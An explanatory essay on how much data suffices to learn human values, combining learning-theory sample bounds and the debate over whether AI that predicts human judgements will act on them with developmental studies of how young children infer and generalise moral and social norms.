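# How Much Data Suffices to Learn Human Values

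## What it means to have enough data about values

Value learning means working out from evidence what people want and how they think others should behave, whether a person or a machine does the learning. Developmental psychologists study it in children, who pick up rules of conduct by watching and listening to adults. Computer scientists study it because nobody has managed to write human values down as a program, so engineers try to have software learn them from examples. The amount of evidence varies enormously. A three-year-old may infer a general rule from a single action, while chatbot developers collect hundreds to millions of human judgements.

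Whether a learner has enough data about values depends on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how many examples it needs to learn something to a stated accuracy with a stated probability. This number is called the *sample complexity*. The second is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the right answer, which is called *identifiability*. More data of the same kind can improve the learner's estimate, but it cannot fix a lack of identifiability.

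### A cook and her employer

Suppose a cook starts work in an old man's house and has to find out what he wants. He can tell her that nobody at his table starts eating before the guests have food. That is a *norm*, a rule about what people in some group should or should not do, and she could also have learned it by seeing him scold a nephew for breaking it. She can watch him make his own dinner for a month, and each dinner is then a *demonstration*. Or she can serve him two soups and record which he likes better. That record is a *preference comparison*, which shows that a person judged one of two outputs or behaviours to be better.

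These kinds of data carry different information. A stated norm covers many cases, but only for a listener who understands the words. A demonstration shows what a cook did with the ingredients he had. A comparison shows which of two soups he prefers, but not by how much, and it can cover dishes he would never have cooked himself.

The cook ultimately wants to learn the man's *values*. Values are what a person or system treats as worth pursuing or avoiding, including in new situations. The new situations matter most here, because a list of the man's past dinners contains nothing about a dish he has never seen.

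Machine learning has its own terms for the cook's problem. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation ("soup on cold days"). A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the agent tries to maximize the total. A *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ = 0.9 and each step is a day, a good dinner tomorrow counts for 0.9 of the same dinner tonight, and one the day after counts for 0.81. If the cook assumes that the man pursues some reward function and infers it from his shopping, she is doing *inverse reinforcement learning*. If she fits a scoring rule to his soup comparisons and uses it to rate new recipes, she has built a *reward model*.

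The cook's examples all come from a particular range of situations, such as weekday dinners in winter. That range, with the frequency of each situation, is the *training distribution*. Her *prior* is what she assumes or finds more likely before she sees any data, for example that soap is not an ingredient. A *pretrained model*, which has learned to predict large amounts of text before any training on how to behave, is like a cook who has read a whole library before she enters the kitchen.

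Predicting someone's judgements, representing their values in a usable form and acting on those values are separate achievements, though people who argue about AI often confuse them. A cook who has learned a diner's tastes well might be able to predict what he will say about a dish. She might also have an explicit ranking that someone else could consult for any dish. She might have both and still serve whatever is easiest to make.

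Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, emphasised the middle one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could tell good outcomes from bad with a reliability approaching an average person's, and it gave these judgements on request in a form people could read. He took this as real progress towards a value function that one could plug into a machine, but said explicitly that it did not show GPT-4 cared about human values. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, argued that nobody had disputed that AI would figure out what humans want, and that the open problem was getting it to care. Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the essay Soares was criticising, replied that this missed the argument. He held that human values are both easy for a network to learn and easy to connect to its decisions, so that training produces a system that acts on them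 before it produces a dangerous one. Soares and Pope both expect AI to answer moral questions correctly, so correct answers can't decide between them, but its conduct in unfamiliar situations might.

### How many examples a finite list of rules needs

For a stripped-down version of the cook's problem there is a formula. Suppose she writes a list of H possible rules, each of which sorts every dish into acceptable or unacceptable, and suppose one of them is exactly right. The man never makes a mistake when he accepts or refuses a dish (the labels are noise-free), and the dishes come independently from one fixed distribution. She strikes out every rule that conflicts with an answer and adopts any rule that is left. Let ε be the error rate she will tolerate on future dishes and δ the probability of failure she will accept. Then it suffices to see m examples, where

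m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

and ln is the natural logarithm. Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, credits the theorem to the paper in which Leslie Valiant founded computational learning theory. Valiant's framework goes by the name "probably approximately correct" learning: δ is the "probably" and ε the "approximately".

In the proof, a rule is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of dishes. A bad rule agrees with the man on one random dish with probability below 1 − ε, and on m independent dishes with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most H bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with him on all m dishes is at most H·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

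Suppose the man's values take 1,000 bits to state, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. There are 2^1000 rules of that length, so ln H is about 693. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, and with ε = 0.01 the bound is roughly 70,000 examples. If his values take a million bits, the bound is about 69 million examples.

The number of examples needed grows linearly with the length of the description, so doubling the number of candidate rules adds only 69 examples. Reducing the chance of failure from one in twenty to one in a million adds only about 1,100. Improving accuracy takes much more data, since lowering the error rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the total number of examples by ten.

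The formula also quantifies how much prior knowledge helps. As *Occam's Razor and PAC Learning* (2014) points out, if a learner can find a rule consistent with the data in either of two lists, the shorter list gives the stronger guarantee, provided she chose it before seeing the data. But if the right rule isn't on her list, this sort of theory can guarantee only an error within ε of that of the best rule on the list.

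In a firefighter simulation from *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents weigh two values, professionalism and proximity, and a learner has to recover the weights. When the learner was given the functions that measure each value, it recovered the weights almost perfectly, apart from rounding. Those functions supplied most of the answer, because they already defined what "professionalism" means and left the learner to find only the relative importance of the two values.

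The same two tolerances appear when the data are demonstrations. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) defines sample complexity as a number m(ε, δ) such that a learner given at least that many demonstrations meets the accuracy target ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee must hold for every distribution of questions and for any reward function in the class that could be the true one.

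### What the guarantee leaves out

The formula's guarantee holds only when the examples used to test the learner come from the same distribution as the examples used to train it.

Suppose the man refuses every dish with nuts in it. The cook considers two rules: he dislikes the taste of nuts, or he is allergic to them. At every dinner she has seen, the nuts were either absent or easy to taste, so the two rules agree on every example. Both have zero error on the training distribution, and 70,000 or even 70 billion more dinners of the same sort would not rule out either one. The rules first disagree when she fries something in a refined peanut oil that nobody could taste. The dish is fine if he only dislikes the taste of nuts, but it may kill him if he is allergic.

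She has fully met the guarantee and still doesn't know what she most needs to know. A very small amount of a different kind of data would help, and she could get it by asking him. A reader commenting on Hilton's essay *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* made the general point that, for any level of performance on a training set, many policies reach that level, some good and some bad.

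Even within the training distribution, a low error rate is not always enough, because the bound counts all mistakes equally, regardless of severity. An error rate of 1% is harmless if it means one dinner in a hundred is too salty, but disastrous if that dinner contains peanut oil and the diner is allergic.

A learner that prefers the simpler rule would have little basis for choosing between "dislikes nuts" and "is allergic to nuts", because the two are about equally simple. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that a preference for simplicity is not enough to identify what people want when they act imperfectly. Even when an agent acts perfectly, unlimited demonstrations may not determine its reward function.

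### How long is a description of human values?

The bound turns a philosophical question into a quantity someone could try to estimate, the number of bits needed to describe human values. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2007 that this number is large. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he imagines a device that brings about any outcome its user can specify. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you specify that she should get as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. If you add a clause ruling out explosions, she falls from a window instead. Each added clause leaves out something else you cared about, and Yudkowsky concludes that the full description of your judgements is finite but not small.

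In *Complexity of value*, a later statement of the thesis, Yudkowsky considers an AI that has to do right "without further looking at humans", a condition that critics of the thesis sometimes omit. He argues that such an AI's goal must contain many independent facts that no simple principle generates, and that leaving some out can be ruinous. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value if the missing part was the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy it.

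Yudkowsky contrasts values with factual reasoning, which has a compact core (roughly, prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence), so skill at one factual problem carries over to very different ones. If values have no such core, good performance on many moral problems is weak evidence about the next unfamiliar one. Labelled examples may also, as in the peanut oil case, never contain the distinctions needed to settle some of those 1,000 bytes. The formula above gives about 555,000 examples for 8,000 bits, but even that many examples can't determine 50 of the bytes if those bytes make no difference to any example in the set.

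The case that values have no short description rests partly on a counting argument. There are far fewer short strings than long ones, so most long strings have no short equivalent. But this is true of strings picked at random, and human values are not random, because they come out of a particular biology and history.

The essay *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* uses biology to set an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that produces human values, which is their Kolmogorov complexity. With unlimited computing power, one could simulate people from the human genome and some supporting data, about ten gigabytes in all, and study what they want. Nobody could use such a description, so the essay also estimates the size of one that a system of roughly human ability could read. It arrives at somewhere between 10^8 and 10^12 bytes, based on parenting manuals and zookeeping textbooks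 at the low end and a large illustrated library at the high end. These are guesses to the nearest power of ten at best, but even with the lowest of them, the bound gives about 55 billion examples, far more than people could label by hand.

The reply is that no real learner starts from nothing. A reader's comment on the same essay proposes measuring *relative* complexity, the length of the description a learner would still need if it already had a copy of the internet. That number is much smaller, and arguably the one that matters. For example, a cook who knows what nuts and allergies are can work out from "he is allergic to nuts" that peanut oil, marzipan and an unwashed chopping board are risky, while a cook who had never come across food would need to be told about each ingredient separately.

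Pretrained models seem to start with some knowledge of human values. *Alignment is Proven Tractable* (2026) argues that a language model already has a rough grasp of "happiness" from how people use the word, so developers can now state the values they want in English. The essay also acknowledges that those values do not yet generalize as far as anyone would like. Hilton observes that the instruction "be intent aligned" (try to do what your users want) contains very little information for a model capable enough to understand it. If prior knowledge cut the unknown part to 100 bits, the bound would require about 7,200 examples, and a few thousand examples can change how a pretrained model behaves.

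The claim and the reply are compatible, since one concerns absolute description length and the other concerns description length relative to what the learner knows. Yudkowsky added a preface in 2024 to stress that the argument had always been about what one must get an AI to *want*, not what it could predict. The remaining disagreement is over whether a short instruction, given to a learner that understands it, reliably determines what the learner pursues.

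The "few thousand examples" are only the last step of training, and the rest of the information came from an enormous quantity of text. Hilton gives reasons to doubt that even this last step will stay small. Each reward carries little information, which is why systems that learn simple video games from scratch can need tens or hundreds of millions of samples. Models may also need more instruction as they take on harder and more specialised work.

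Description length and sample size are linked through ln H, but description length alone doesn't determine how many examples a learner needs. The bound gives a number that suffices, and a learner may get by with fewer. One yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so identifying an arbitrary 1,000-bit rule exactly takes at least 1,000 answers, a minimum far below the 70,000 given by the bound. Some rules with endless descriptions are also easy to learn. Suppose the old man sends back any soup below a certain temperature. Written out exactly, that temperature could have infinitely many digits, so the bound for finite lists doesn't apply. Yet a cook who uses the lowest temperature the old man has accepted so far as the cutoff needs only about 300 soups to be 95% sure of an error rate under 1%.

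The number of dimensions along which human values vary doesn't measure how much information it takes to describe them. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that values may vary along only a few dimensions, and one commenter supports this with the finding that a single direction in a language model's internal activity can track how good or bad something is. Another replies that the model probably also has a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. A single direction is enough inside the model because the rest of the network already contains the concept.

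## What three-year-olds infer from a single action

Young children seem to pick up norms from almost no evidence. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which three-year-olds inferred a norm that did not exist. The children saw an adult do something pointless with an odd object once. A hand puppet then handled the object differently, and the researchers watched whether the children objected.

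### A puppet and a bag of rubbish

The first experiment tested 48 children aged 36 to 40 months from daycare centres in a German city, with 16 in each of three conditions. In a warm-up game, the puppet, a polar bear called Max, made obvious mistakes, such as putting a disk on a peg the wrong way round, so that the children would feel free to correct him. Then Max went to sleep. An adult rummaged in her bag, laughed at what she found, and did something with it as if the idea had just come to her. For example, she held a hooked stick flat and pulled a small coloured object towards herself.

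In the teaching condition she first made eye contact with the child and said "Look!" In the intentional condition a stranger did the same thing at the next table and paid the child no attention. In the accidental condition the stranger moved the object by mistake and said "Oops!" Max then woke up and pulled the object with the stick held upright, which worked just as well. Each child saw four such episodes with different objects.

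The researchers counted it as a protest if the child told Max he was doing it wrong, ordered him to do it the adult's way, showed him how, or told on him to the adult. The children averaged 1.56 protests out of a possible four after teaching, 1.13 after the stranger's deliberate action, and 0.38 after the accident.

Children might think a tool from someone's own bag had a proper use, so the second experiment, with 48 new children, used junk instead. The adult found some on the child's chair, threw it into a trash bag, and later said she had nothing else to show. After that, someone took a piece of bark or a crumpled sandwich wrapper out of the bag and did something odd with it. The averages were lower, at 0.94, 0.81 and 0.19, but the pattern was the same.

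The children could learn from the adult's action which way of pushing the sandwich wrapper to treat as correct. But there was no correct way, and they had no evidence that one existed or that it applied to a polar bear who had been asleep at the time. They must have brought that assumption with them, so it belongs to what the previous section called their prior. They did use some evidence, since they rarely treated an accidental action this way. Schmidt and colleagues call the tendency "promiscuous normativity". They say children can't be reading a norm into every deliberate action they see, and suggest that the effect depends on the action being arbitrary and apparently done for its own sake.

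The experiments are therefore evidence about how quickly children infer rules, not how accurately. Someone who assumes that deliberate, pointless-looking behaviour follows a rule will quickly learn how people hold a fork or greet a neighbour, but will also learn rules that nobody has. Whether the assumption helps overall depends on how much of this behaviour is actually conventional, which the experiments didn't measure.

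The protest rates were also low. The 16 children averaged 0.81 protests each, or 13 in about 64 episodes, compared with three after accidents. Even in the first experiment, children whom the adult had taught directly let Max carry on in about six episodes out of ten. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy to speak up, and note that rates are sometimes no higher in studies where an adult states the rule in words. Silence could equally mean that a child had inferred no rule. The count also includes remarks like "Not like this!", which may express a rule or only surprise.

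The difference between deliberate and accidental actions was statistically significant in both experiments (p = 0.022 and p = 0.025), which is reassuring with groups this small. The evidence that teaching and merely watching have similar effects is weaker. The study found no significant difference between them, but with 16 children in each group it could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Later and earlier studies

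Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 2016 experiments, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), appears to conflict with them. In the earlier study, young children inferred a norm when an adult performed an action as if it were familiar, in contrast to when the adult seemed to be inventing it on the spot. The adults in 2016 also seemed to be inventing their actions. The two results may be compatible, because the 2016 experiments compared invented actions with accidents, while the 2011 study compared them with familiar actions. Children might protest most about familiar actions, less about invented ones and hardly at all about accidents. An experiment that included all three would test this.

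In the closest recent work, no adult modeled the action. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds to come up with a way to play with a toy, and then had a new puppet play with it differently. Five-year-olds protested about as often when they had invented the way of playing and played alone as when they had done both with others. Three-year-olds also protested, but less. Describing the activity as a game with rules or just a way to play made no apparent difference. The children can hardly have thought they were defending an established custom, since they had made up the way of playing a few minutes earlier.

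Michael Tomasello, a developmental psychologist, co-authored all three studies, so confirmation from an unconnected laboratory would add a good deal of support. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) acknowledge that previous studies had not fully ruled out other reasons children might want to perform conventional actions.

*Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024) measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, which widen in surprise. The infants reacted when a group shunned someone who behaved like everyone else, or welcomed someone who didn't, so children may form some link between conformity and approval well before age three. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) found that children changed their behaviour after a brief exposure to how people treated one another in an unfamiliar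 setting.

Children outside Germany also enforce norms. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) studied 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. The children often corrected a peer who broke the rules of a new game, though how often and how they did so varied from place to place. But they had learned the rules beforehand, so the study doesn't test whether they would infer a norm from a single action.

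### Why a narrow rule can win

Someone who believes there is a rule may still not know what it is. Suppose a teacher scolds a child for knocking over another child's tower. The scolding fits both "do not knock towers over" and "do not let towers get knocked over". The cook in the previous section, who crossed out every rule that conflicted with the evidence and picked any that remained, would have no reason to prefer either.

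A learner can do better by also considering how likely each rule made the evidence. Among rules that fit all the examples, she should give the most support to the narrowest, the one that allows the fewest possible examples. This is the *size principle*. The philosopher Joshua May (2023) illustrates it with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*. A friend owns dice with between six and ten sides, picks one at random, and rolls it 12 times. Every roll comes up below 6.

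Any of the dice could have produced 12 rolls in a row below 6. With a six-sided die, the chance of rolling below 6 is 5/6 each time, so the chance of doing it 12 times in a row is (5/6)^12, or about 11%. With a ten-sided die, it is (1/2)^12, or about 0.02%. The rolls are therefore (10/6)^12, or about 460, times as likely with the six-sided die.

One roll would have favoured the six-sided die by only 5 to 3. The advantage multiplies with each example, so the principle is weak for a single observation unless one candidate is much narrower than the other. A large difference in how common the candidates are can also outweigh it. If the friend had picked the die from a sack with 460 ten-sided dice for every six-sided one, the two kinds would be about equally likely after the 12 rolls.

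Young children appear to reason like this about words. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word for a Dalmatian. After one Dalmatian they applied the word to dogs in general, but after three they applied it only to Dalmatians, without having to be told that it didn't apply to other dogs. This is presumably because three Dalmatians in a row would be an odd coincidence if the word meant "dog".

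*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to norms. The teacher's rule might forbid only knocking a tower over (the narrow rule), or it might also forbid failing to stop one from falling (the wide rule). As an invented example, suppose there are 100 equally common ways to break the wide rule, of which 25 involve knocking a tower over and 75 involve failing to stop one from falling. A scolding for one particular act of knocking over then has probability 1/25 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the wide one, so it favours the narrow rule by 4 to 1. Four such scoldings favour it by 4^4, or 256 to 1. A child could therefore learn to distinguish doing from allowing without anyone telling her that allowing is fine.

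The calculation depends on how the examples reach the child. In answer to a reader's question, Lopez says that the learner expects them to be random and representative. But teachers may more easily notice a child who knocks over a tower than one who watches it fall. If a teacher has the wide rule in mind but nine out of ten scoldings are for knocking over towers, four such scoldings in a row have a probability of about 66% under that rule, and they favour the narrow rule by only 1.5 to 1. A learner who wrongly assumes the examples are random will then be confident in a rule that is too narrow. The cook could make the same mistake with peanut oil. If every dish the old man refused tasted of nuts, the size principle would favour "he dislikes the taste" over "he is allergic", because the first rule covers fewer dishes.

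In practice, people read rules narrowly. In the experiments by Nichols and colleagues, participants needed only one example of somebody intentionally causing an outcome to infer that the rule prohibited causing it but not letting it happen. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post on the experiments, adds that participants readily extended a rule to new actions with new harmful results, but not to failures to prevent harm unless the training examples had included such a failure. The participants seem to have been adults, who had already learned many rules.

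### Expectations about rules

Under the size principle, a single violation favors a narrow rule over a wide one only weakly, unless the narrow rule covers a tiny part of the wide one. When the evidence is this weak, people who settle on the narrow rule are probably also relying on what they already believe about rules. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, investigated where that belief might come from. They call a rule *act-based* if it prohibits producing an outcome and *consequence-based* if it also prohibits allowing it. Most rules people meet are act-based, so people may have learned to expect new rules to be act-based too. A learned expectation about rules in general is called an *overhypothesis*.

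In the first study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules and were then given a new one. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule prohibited allowing the outcome. In the second study, learning three consequence-based rules beforehand had a stronger effect than learning one. The third study used laws, some of which punished accidents as well as deliberate acts. Participants who had read those laws were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too.

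Together, these two ideas imply that the same example can leave a learner nearly certain or undecided, depending on the rules she has already learned. Suppose she counts the rules she has met of each kind, adds one to each count so that neither starts at zero, and uses the ratio as her prior odds. She then sees one violation that favours the act-based reading by 4 to 1, as in the invented tower example. If she has already learned three act-based rules, her prior odds are also 4 to 1 for that reading, and the violation raises them to 16 to 1. If she has instead learned one consequence-based rule, she ends at 2 to 1 for the act-based reading, and if she has learned three, the two readings are equally likely.

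The number of examples of a new rule is therefore a poor measure of how much data a person needed to learn it. Three earlier rules were enough to influence the participants in these studies, but they seem to have been adults, who had already learned other rules over decades. A three-year-old has also learned some rules, though fewer. How many she has heard, and whether some of her expectations are innate, are separate questions.

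People also have expectations about cases that no rule mentions. Nichols and Gaus, in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), found that American adults taught only prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, while those taught only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Those taught one of each still tended to assume that the rest was allowed, though less so if an action might be harmful. They seem to have reasoned that a helpful teacher who lists what is forbidden would have listed everything important. This is sensible if the teacher is thorough, but otherwise it leads people to assume that a forbidden action the teacher left out is allowed.

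### To whom the rule applies

Rules also differ in whom they bind, and researchers have tested the size principle on children with rules of this kind. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, told 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight about an island with about 100 inhabitants. In most versions, the islanders belonged to two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and the same proportion of each group wore, say, ribbons. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, were each labelled "against the rule". They had to judge whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking the rule too.

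The experimenters varied the share of the population that belonged to the violators' group. If ribbons are forbidden to everyone and the group makes up 20% of the island, four independently drawn violators would all belong to it only once in 625 times, so the evidence favours a rule for that group alone by 625 to 1. If the group makes up 80%, the coincidence is unremarkable, and the same four violations favour the narrow rule by only about 2.4 to 1. The table shows how often the people in the study would apply the rule to the other group, compared with a learner who starts with no preference between the two rules and follows the size principle exactly.

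| Size of the group with the violations | Unbiased learner | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | – |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | – |

The adults' answers shifted in the predicted direction. They also applied the rule to outsiders far more often than the unbiased learner would, and Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a prior in favour of rules that bind everyone. Such a prior can't fully explain the results, because if the adults' percentages reflect how strongly they believed in the wide rule, the prior would have to favour that rule by about 240 to 1 in the first row but only about 2 to 1 in the third. The adults responded to the group sizes much less than the formula requires, perhaps because they doubted that the experimenters had picked the four violators at random.

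The children's results differed by age. When the violations came from the 20% minority, seven- and eight-year-olds extended the rule to the other group 38% of the time, not reliably more often than adults. Five- and six-year-olds did so 66% of the time. In the trials that the researchers could interpret, these younger children applied the rule to everyone, including a purple visitor from elsewhere, 62% of the time when the violators came from the minority and 58% when they came from the majority, so the evidence hardly affected their judgements. They did somewhat better when they put the rule in their own words. The age difference is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers divided the children into two age groups only after a first analysis gave borderline results, and they had to drop 22% of the children's trials.

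Younger children can use this kind of statistical evidence in other settings. Partington and colleagues cite a study in which three- and four-year-olds watched someone pick blue flowers out of a box that held mostly red circles, and concluded that she liked blue flowers. One explanation is that children treat a preference as belonging to one person and a norm as belonging to everybody. That would fit with the three-year-olds expecting Max to follow a rule he had never seen. It would also make the size principle, which pushes learners towards narrow rules, a doubtful explanation of their behaviour. No experiment here shows children that young using the size principle to work out a norm.

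The wording of the evidence also affects what children infer. In earlier studies that Partington and colleagues discuss, experimenters said that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones. Most children between three and twelve then said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries. Children seem to infer a rule for a group from a general statement about that group, whereas after four separate violations many think the rule applies to everyone.

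### What lists of violations leave out

The philosopher Shaun Nichols, who took part in most of this work on rule learning, developed it into a theory in his book *Rational rules*. He argues that children use general-purpose statistical reasoning to learn the main features of moral rules, mostly from what adults tell them. In his review, May agrees that such learning is often rational, but doubts that it covers enough of morality.

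One of May's doubts concerns exceptions. Parents tell children not to lie but seldom list the circumstances in which lying is all right. May thinks children work these out over time from experience and some deliberation, since nobody gets punished for a white lie and hearing one doesn't hurt much. The size principle could account for part of this. If adults scold only harmful lies, the narrower rule "do not tell harmful lies" gains support over "do not lie" with each scolding. But the principle only ranks rules the learner already has in mind, so the child must first have thought that harmlessness might matter, and a rule about lying has many other possible exceptions.

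May also points out that many ordinary wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can explain how people learn that these are wrong, since a learner who hears people criticised for omissions should adopt a rule that covers them. But a learner who has come to expect act-based rules from experience would need that extra evidence, and the adults in the 2016 experiments did not apply a rule to omissions until they had seen an example.

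May's most far-reaching objection is about adults. In Nichols's account, people learn rules mainly from what parents and society call a violation, and society can be wrong. A child who learned flawlessly from a community where only men may vote would conclude that only men may vote. Yet people sometimes abandon such rules, and May argues that they often do so because they notice an inconsistency. His example is the rapid change in American attitudes towards gay people. Polls show the shift across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so it did not come mainly from younger people replacing older ones. Many people already loved a daughter or respected a colleague who then came out, and they could not reconcile that love or respect with condemning other gay people. They revised the norm without any authority telling them that being gay was no longer a violation.

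*Learning social rules* describes another route to the same kind of revision, which is to ask what a rule is for. If the point of voting is to give people a say in how they are governed, it is hard to find a version of that purpose that applies to men and not to women. In a society where only men can vote, more examples of who may vote would only confirm the existing rule. The learner has to consider the rule's purpose to see what is wrong with it, and she can do that without any labelled cases.

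## How much moral instruction children receive at home

Adults had already spent years correcting the three-year-olds who told a toy polar bear that he was using a stick wrongly. That earlier evidence partly explains why the children needed so little more. Researchers can estimate how much correction children receive at home by visiting families and counting the corrections, or by searching large collections of transcribed family talk.

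### Ten interventions an hour

For *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, Dahl (2016) sent observers into the homes of 26 families in the western United States. The first visit took place when the child was 14 months old, and most families had further visits at 19 and 24 months. There were 72 visits of two and a half hours each, or 180 hours of observation. The observer filmed from a distance and logged every time the mother tried to stop the child from doing something or criticised what the child had done. If her reason wasn't obvious, the observer phoned her afterwards to ask.

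Mothers intervened in 1,861 situations involving harm, danger or mess, an average of 10.3 an hour. Of these, 1,042 concerned mess and inconvenience, such as spilt food, and 699 concerned danger to the child, such as climbing on furniture. Only 120 concerned harm to others, such as hitting, biting or kicking a parent, a sibling or a pet. So mothers made the kind of correction most people would call moral about once every hour and a half. Dahl left out another 6% of situations, including squabbles over property and breaches of convention.

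Mothers also handled harm differently.

| | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Mess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's actions that used physical force | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Commands that were direct ("Don't hit your brother") | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Situations in which she tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Situations in which she compromised or gave in | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Situations in which the child obeyed at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

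When a child got upset, mothers comforted or sympathised in 51% of the situations about mess and 41% of those about danger, but in only 8% of those about harm to others. Coders judged that the dangerous situations could have hurt somebody worse than the harmful ones, so the size of the possible injury doesn't explain the difference. Dahl suggests that mothers are firmer about harm partly because a gate can keep a toddler off the stairs, but nothing keeps him from hitting a brother within reach. His other reason is that a child who falls off the couch learns from the fall, whereas a child who hits somebody feels no pain and has to learn from other people's reactions.

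### From an hour to a year

The observers saw 120 harm situations in 180 hours, or 0.67 an hour. If the child is awake for 12 hours a day and every waking hour is like the observed ones, that makes eight a day and about 2,900 a year. The same calculation gives about 17,000 interventions a year over danger and 25,000 over mess, for a total of about 45,000 including the harm situations.

The second assumption is weaker. Every visit took place at home, included a mealtime, and had both the mother and an older sibling present. Siblings were the targets in 43% of the harm situations, so the estimate for a child without siblings falls to about 1,700 a year. The families were also well educated and knew they were on camera. The figure could be far lower in other societies. Dahl cites the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who found that the Inuit families she lived with rarely corrected very young children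 explicitly.

Counting the children's acts instead of their mothers' responses gives a higher figure. Dahl's dissertation on these families, *Mothers' orientations to infants' moral, prudential, and pragmatic transgressions*, gives the rate of deliberate, unprovoked harm as 0.85 acts an hour at 14 months, 1.42 at 19 months and 1.27 at 24 months. The average over all visits is about 1.2 an hour, or a little over 5,000 a year, which would be the number of corrections for unprovoked harm if every act drew one. But the mothers intervened much less often than that, even counting cases where somebody had provoked the child, so they must have let many acts pass or dealt with several at once. When nobody objects to a blow, a learner gets evidence that hitting is acceptable.

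Very few of the interventions came with a rule. Mothers gave some explanation in 41% of all situations, with no significant difference between harm, danger and mess. When they explained why the child shouldn't hurt somebody, they mentioned the harm itself 63% of the time ("That'll hurt your sister") and put it generally, as in "We don't run in the stairs", only 11% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about 130 general statements a year against harming others. This estimate rests on roughly five cases in the whole study, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

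### What families talk about

Reasons seem to become more common once children can talk. Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008), in *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children’s Everyday Conversations*, searched transcripts of two children between the ages of two and a half and five for words such as "good", "wrong" and "mean". They found 1,333 conversations about moral matters, counting only those that happened to be recorded. The children mostly took an active part, and giving or asking for reasons was one of their main purposes. The two children differed a good deal from each other, so we can't tell from them what is typical.

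*Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a far larger study using the same archive, CHILDES, which holds transcripts of conversations between children and their caretakers. It covers 626,407 utterances by caretakers and 384,695 by children aged one to six, all in English. About 31,000 of all these utterances, or 3%, contained a word from a dictionary of some 2,000 moral terms.

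Some of the 31,000 utterances were not about morality, since "fair" can also mean a place with rides. Ramezani and colleagues asked people to judge a sample of 1,371 utterances and used the answers to label the rest automatically. They also searched more loosely for moral remarks that contain no word from the dictionary, such as "sweetheart one's enough", and found another 200,000. They treat that result with caution because they trained the labelling only on utterances with dictionary words. The moral share of family talk is somewhere between 3% and more than 20%, depending on which search one trusts.

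Most of the moral language concerned care and harm, including over 95% of one-year-olds' moral language. Talk of fairness and cheating grew to over 10% by age six, while talk of loyalty and betrayal never exceeded 2%. The categories are broad enough that a child who says "help Carrie wash dish" counts as expressing care. Caretakers talked more about fairness, while children talked more about cheating and used "fair" mostly to complain that something was unfair.

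Ramezani and colleagues then tested how much a learner could pick up about morality from this speech alone. They trained simple statistical models on the utterances labelled as moral and tested them on tweets, Reddit comments and short rules of thumb about everyday conduct, all written by adults. The first task was to identify whether a text was about morality, where guessing scores 50%. The best-known version of the model, trained on the children's own utterances, scored 63% on tweets, 59% on rules of thumb and 55% on Reddit comments. The second task was to classify a text by which of ten moral themes it expressed, such as care or cheating, where guessing scores 10%. The same model scored 30% on tweets and 17% on rules of thumb.

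These models received each word as a list of numbers that another program had computed from a huge amount of adult text, so that words with similar uses had similar numbers. When Ramezani and colleagues computed the numbers from the family conversations alone, scores fell to between 51% and 54% on the first task and to 13% on the second. Most of what the models had learned therefore came from the adult text, and the children's speech added a little.

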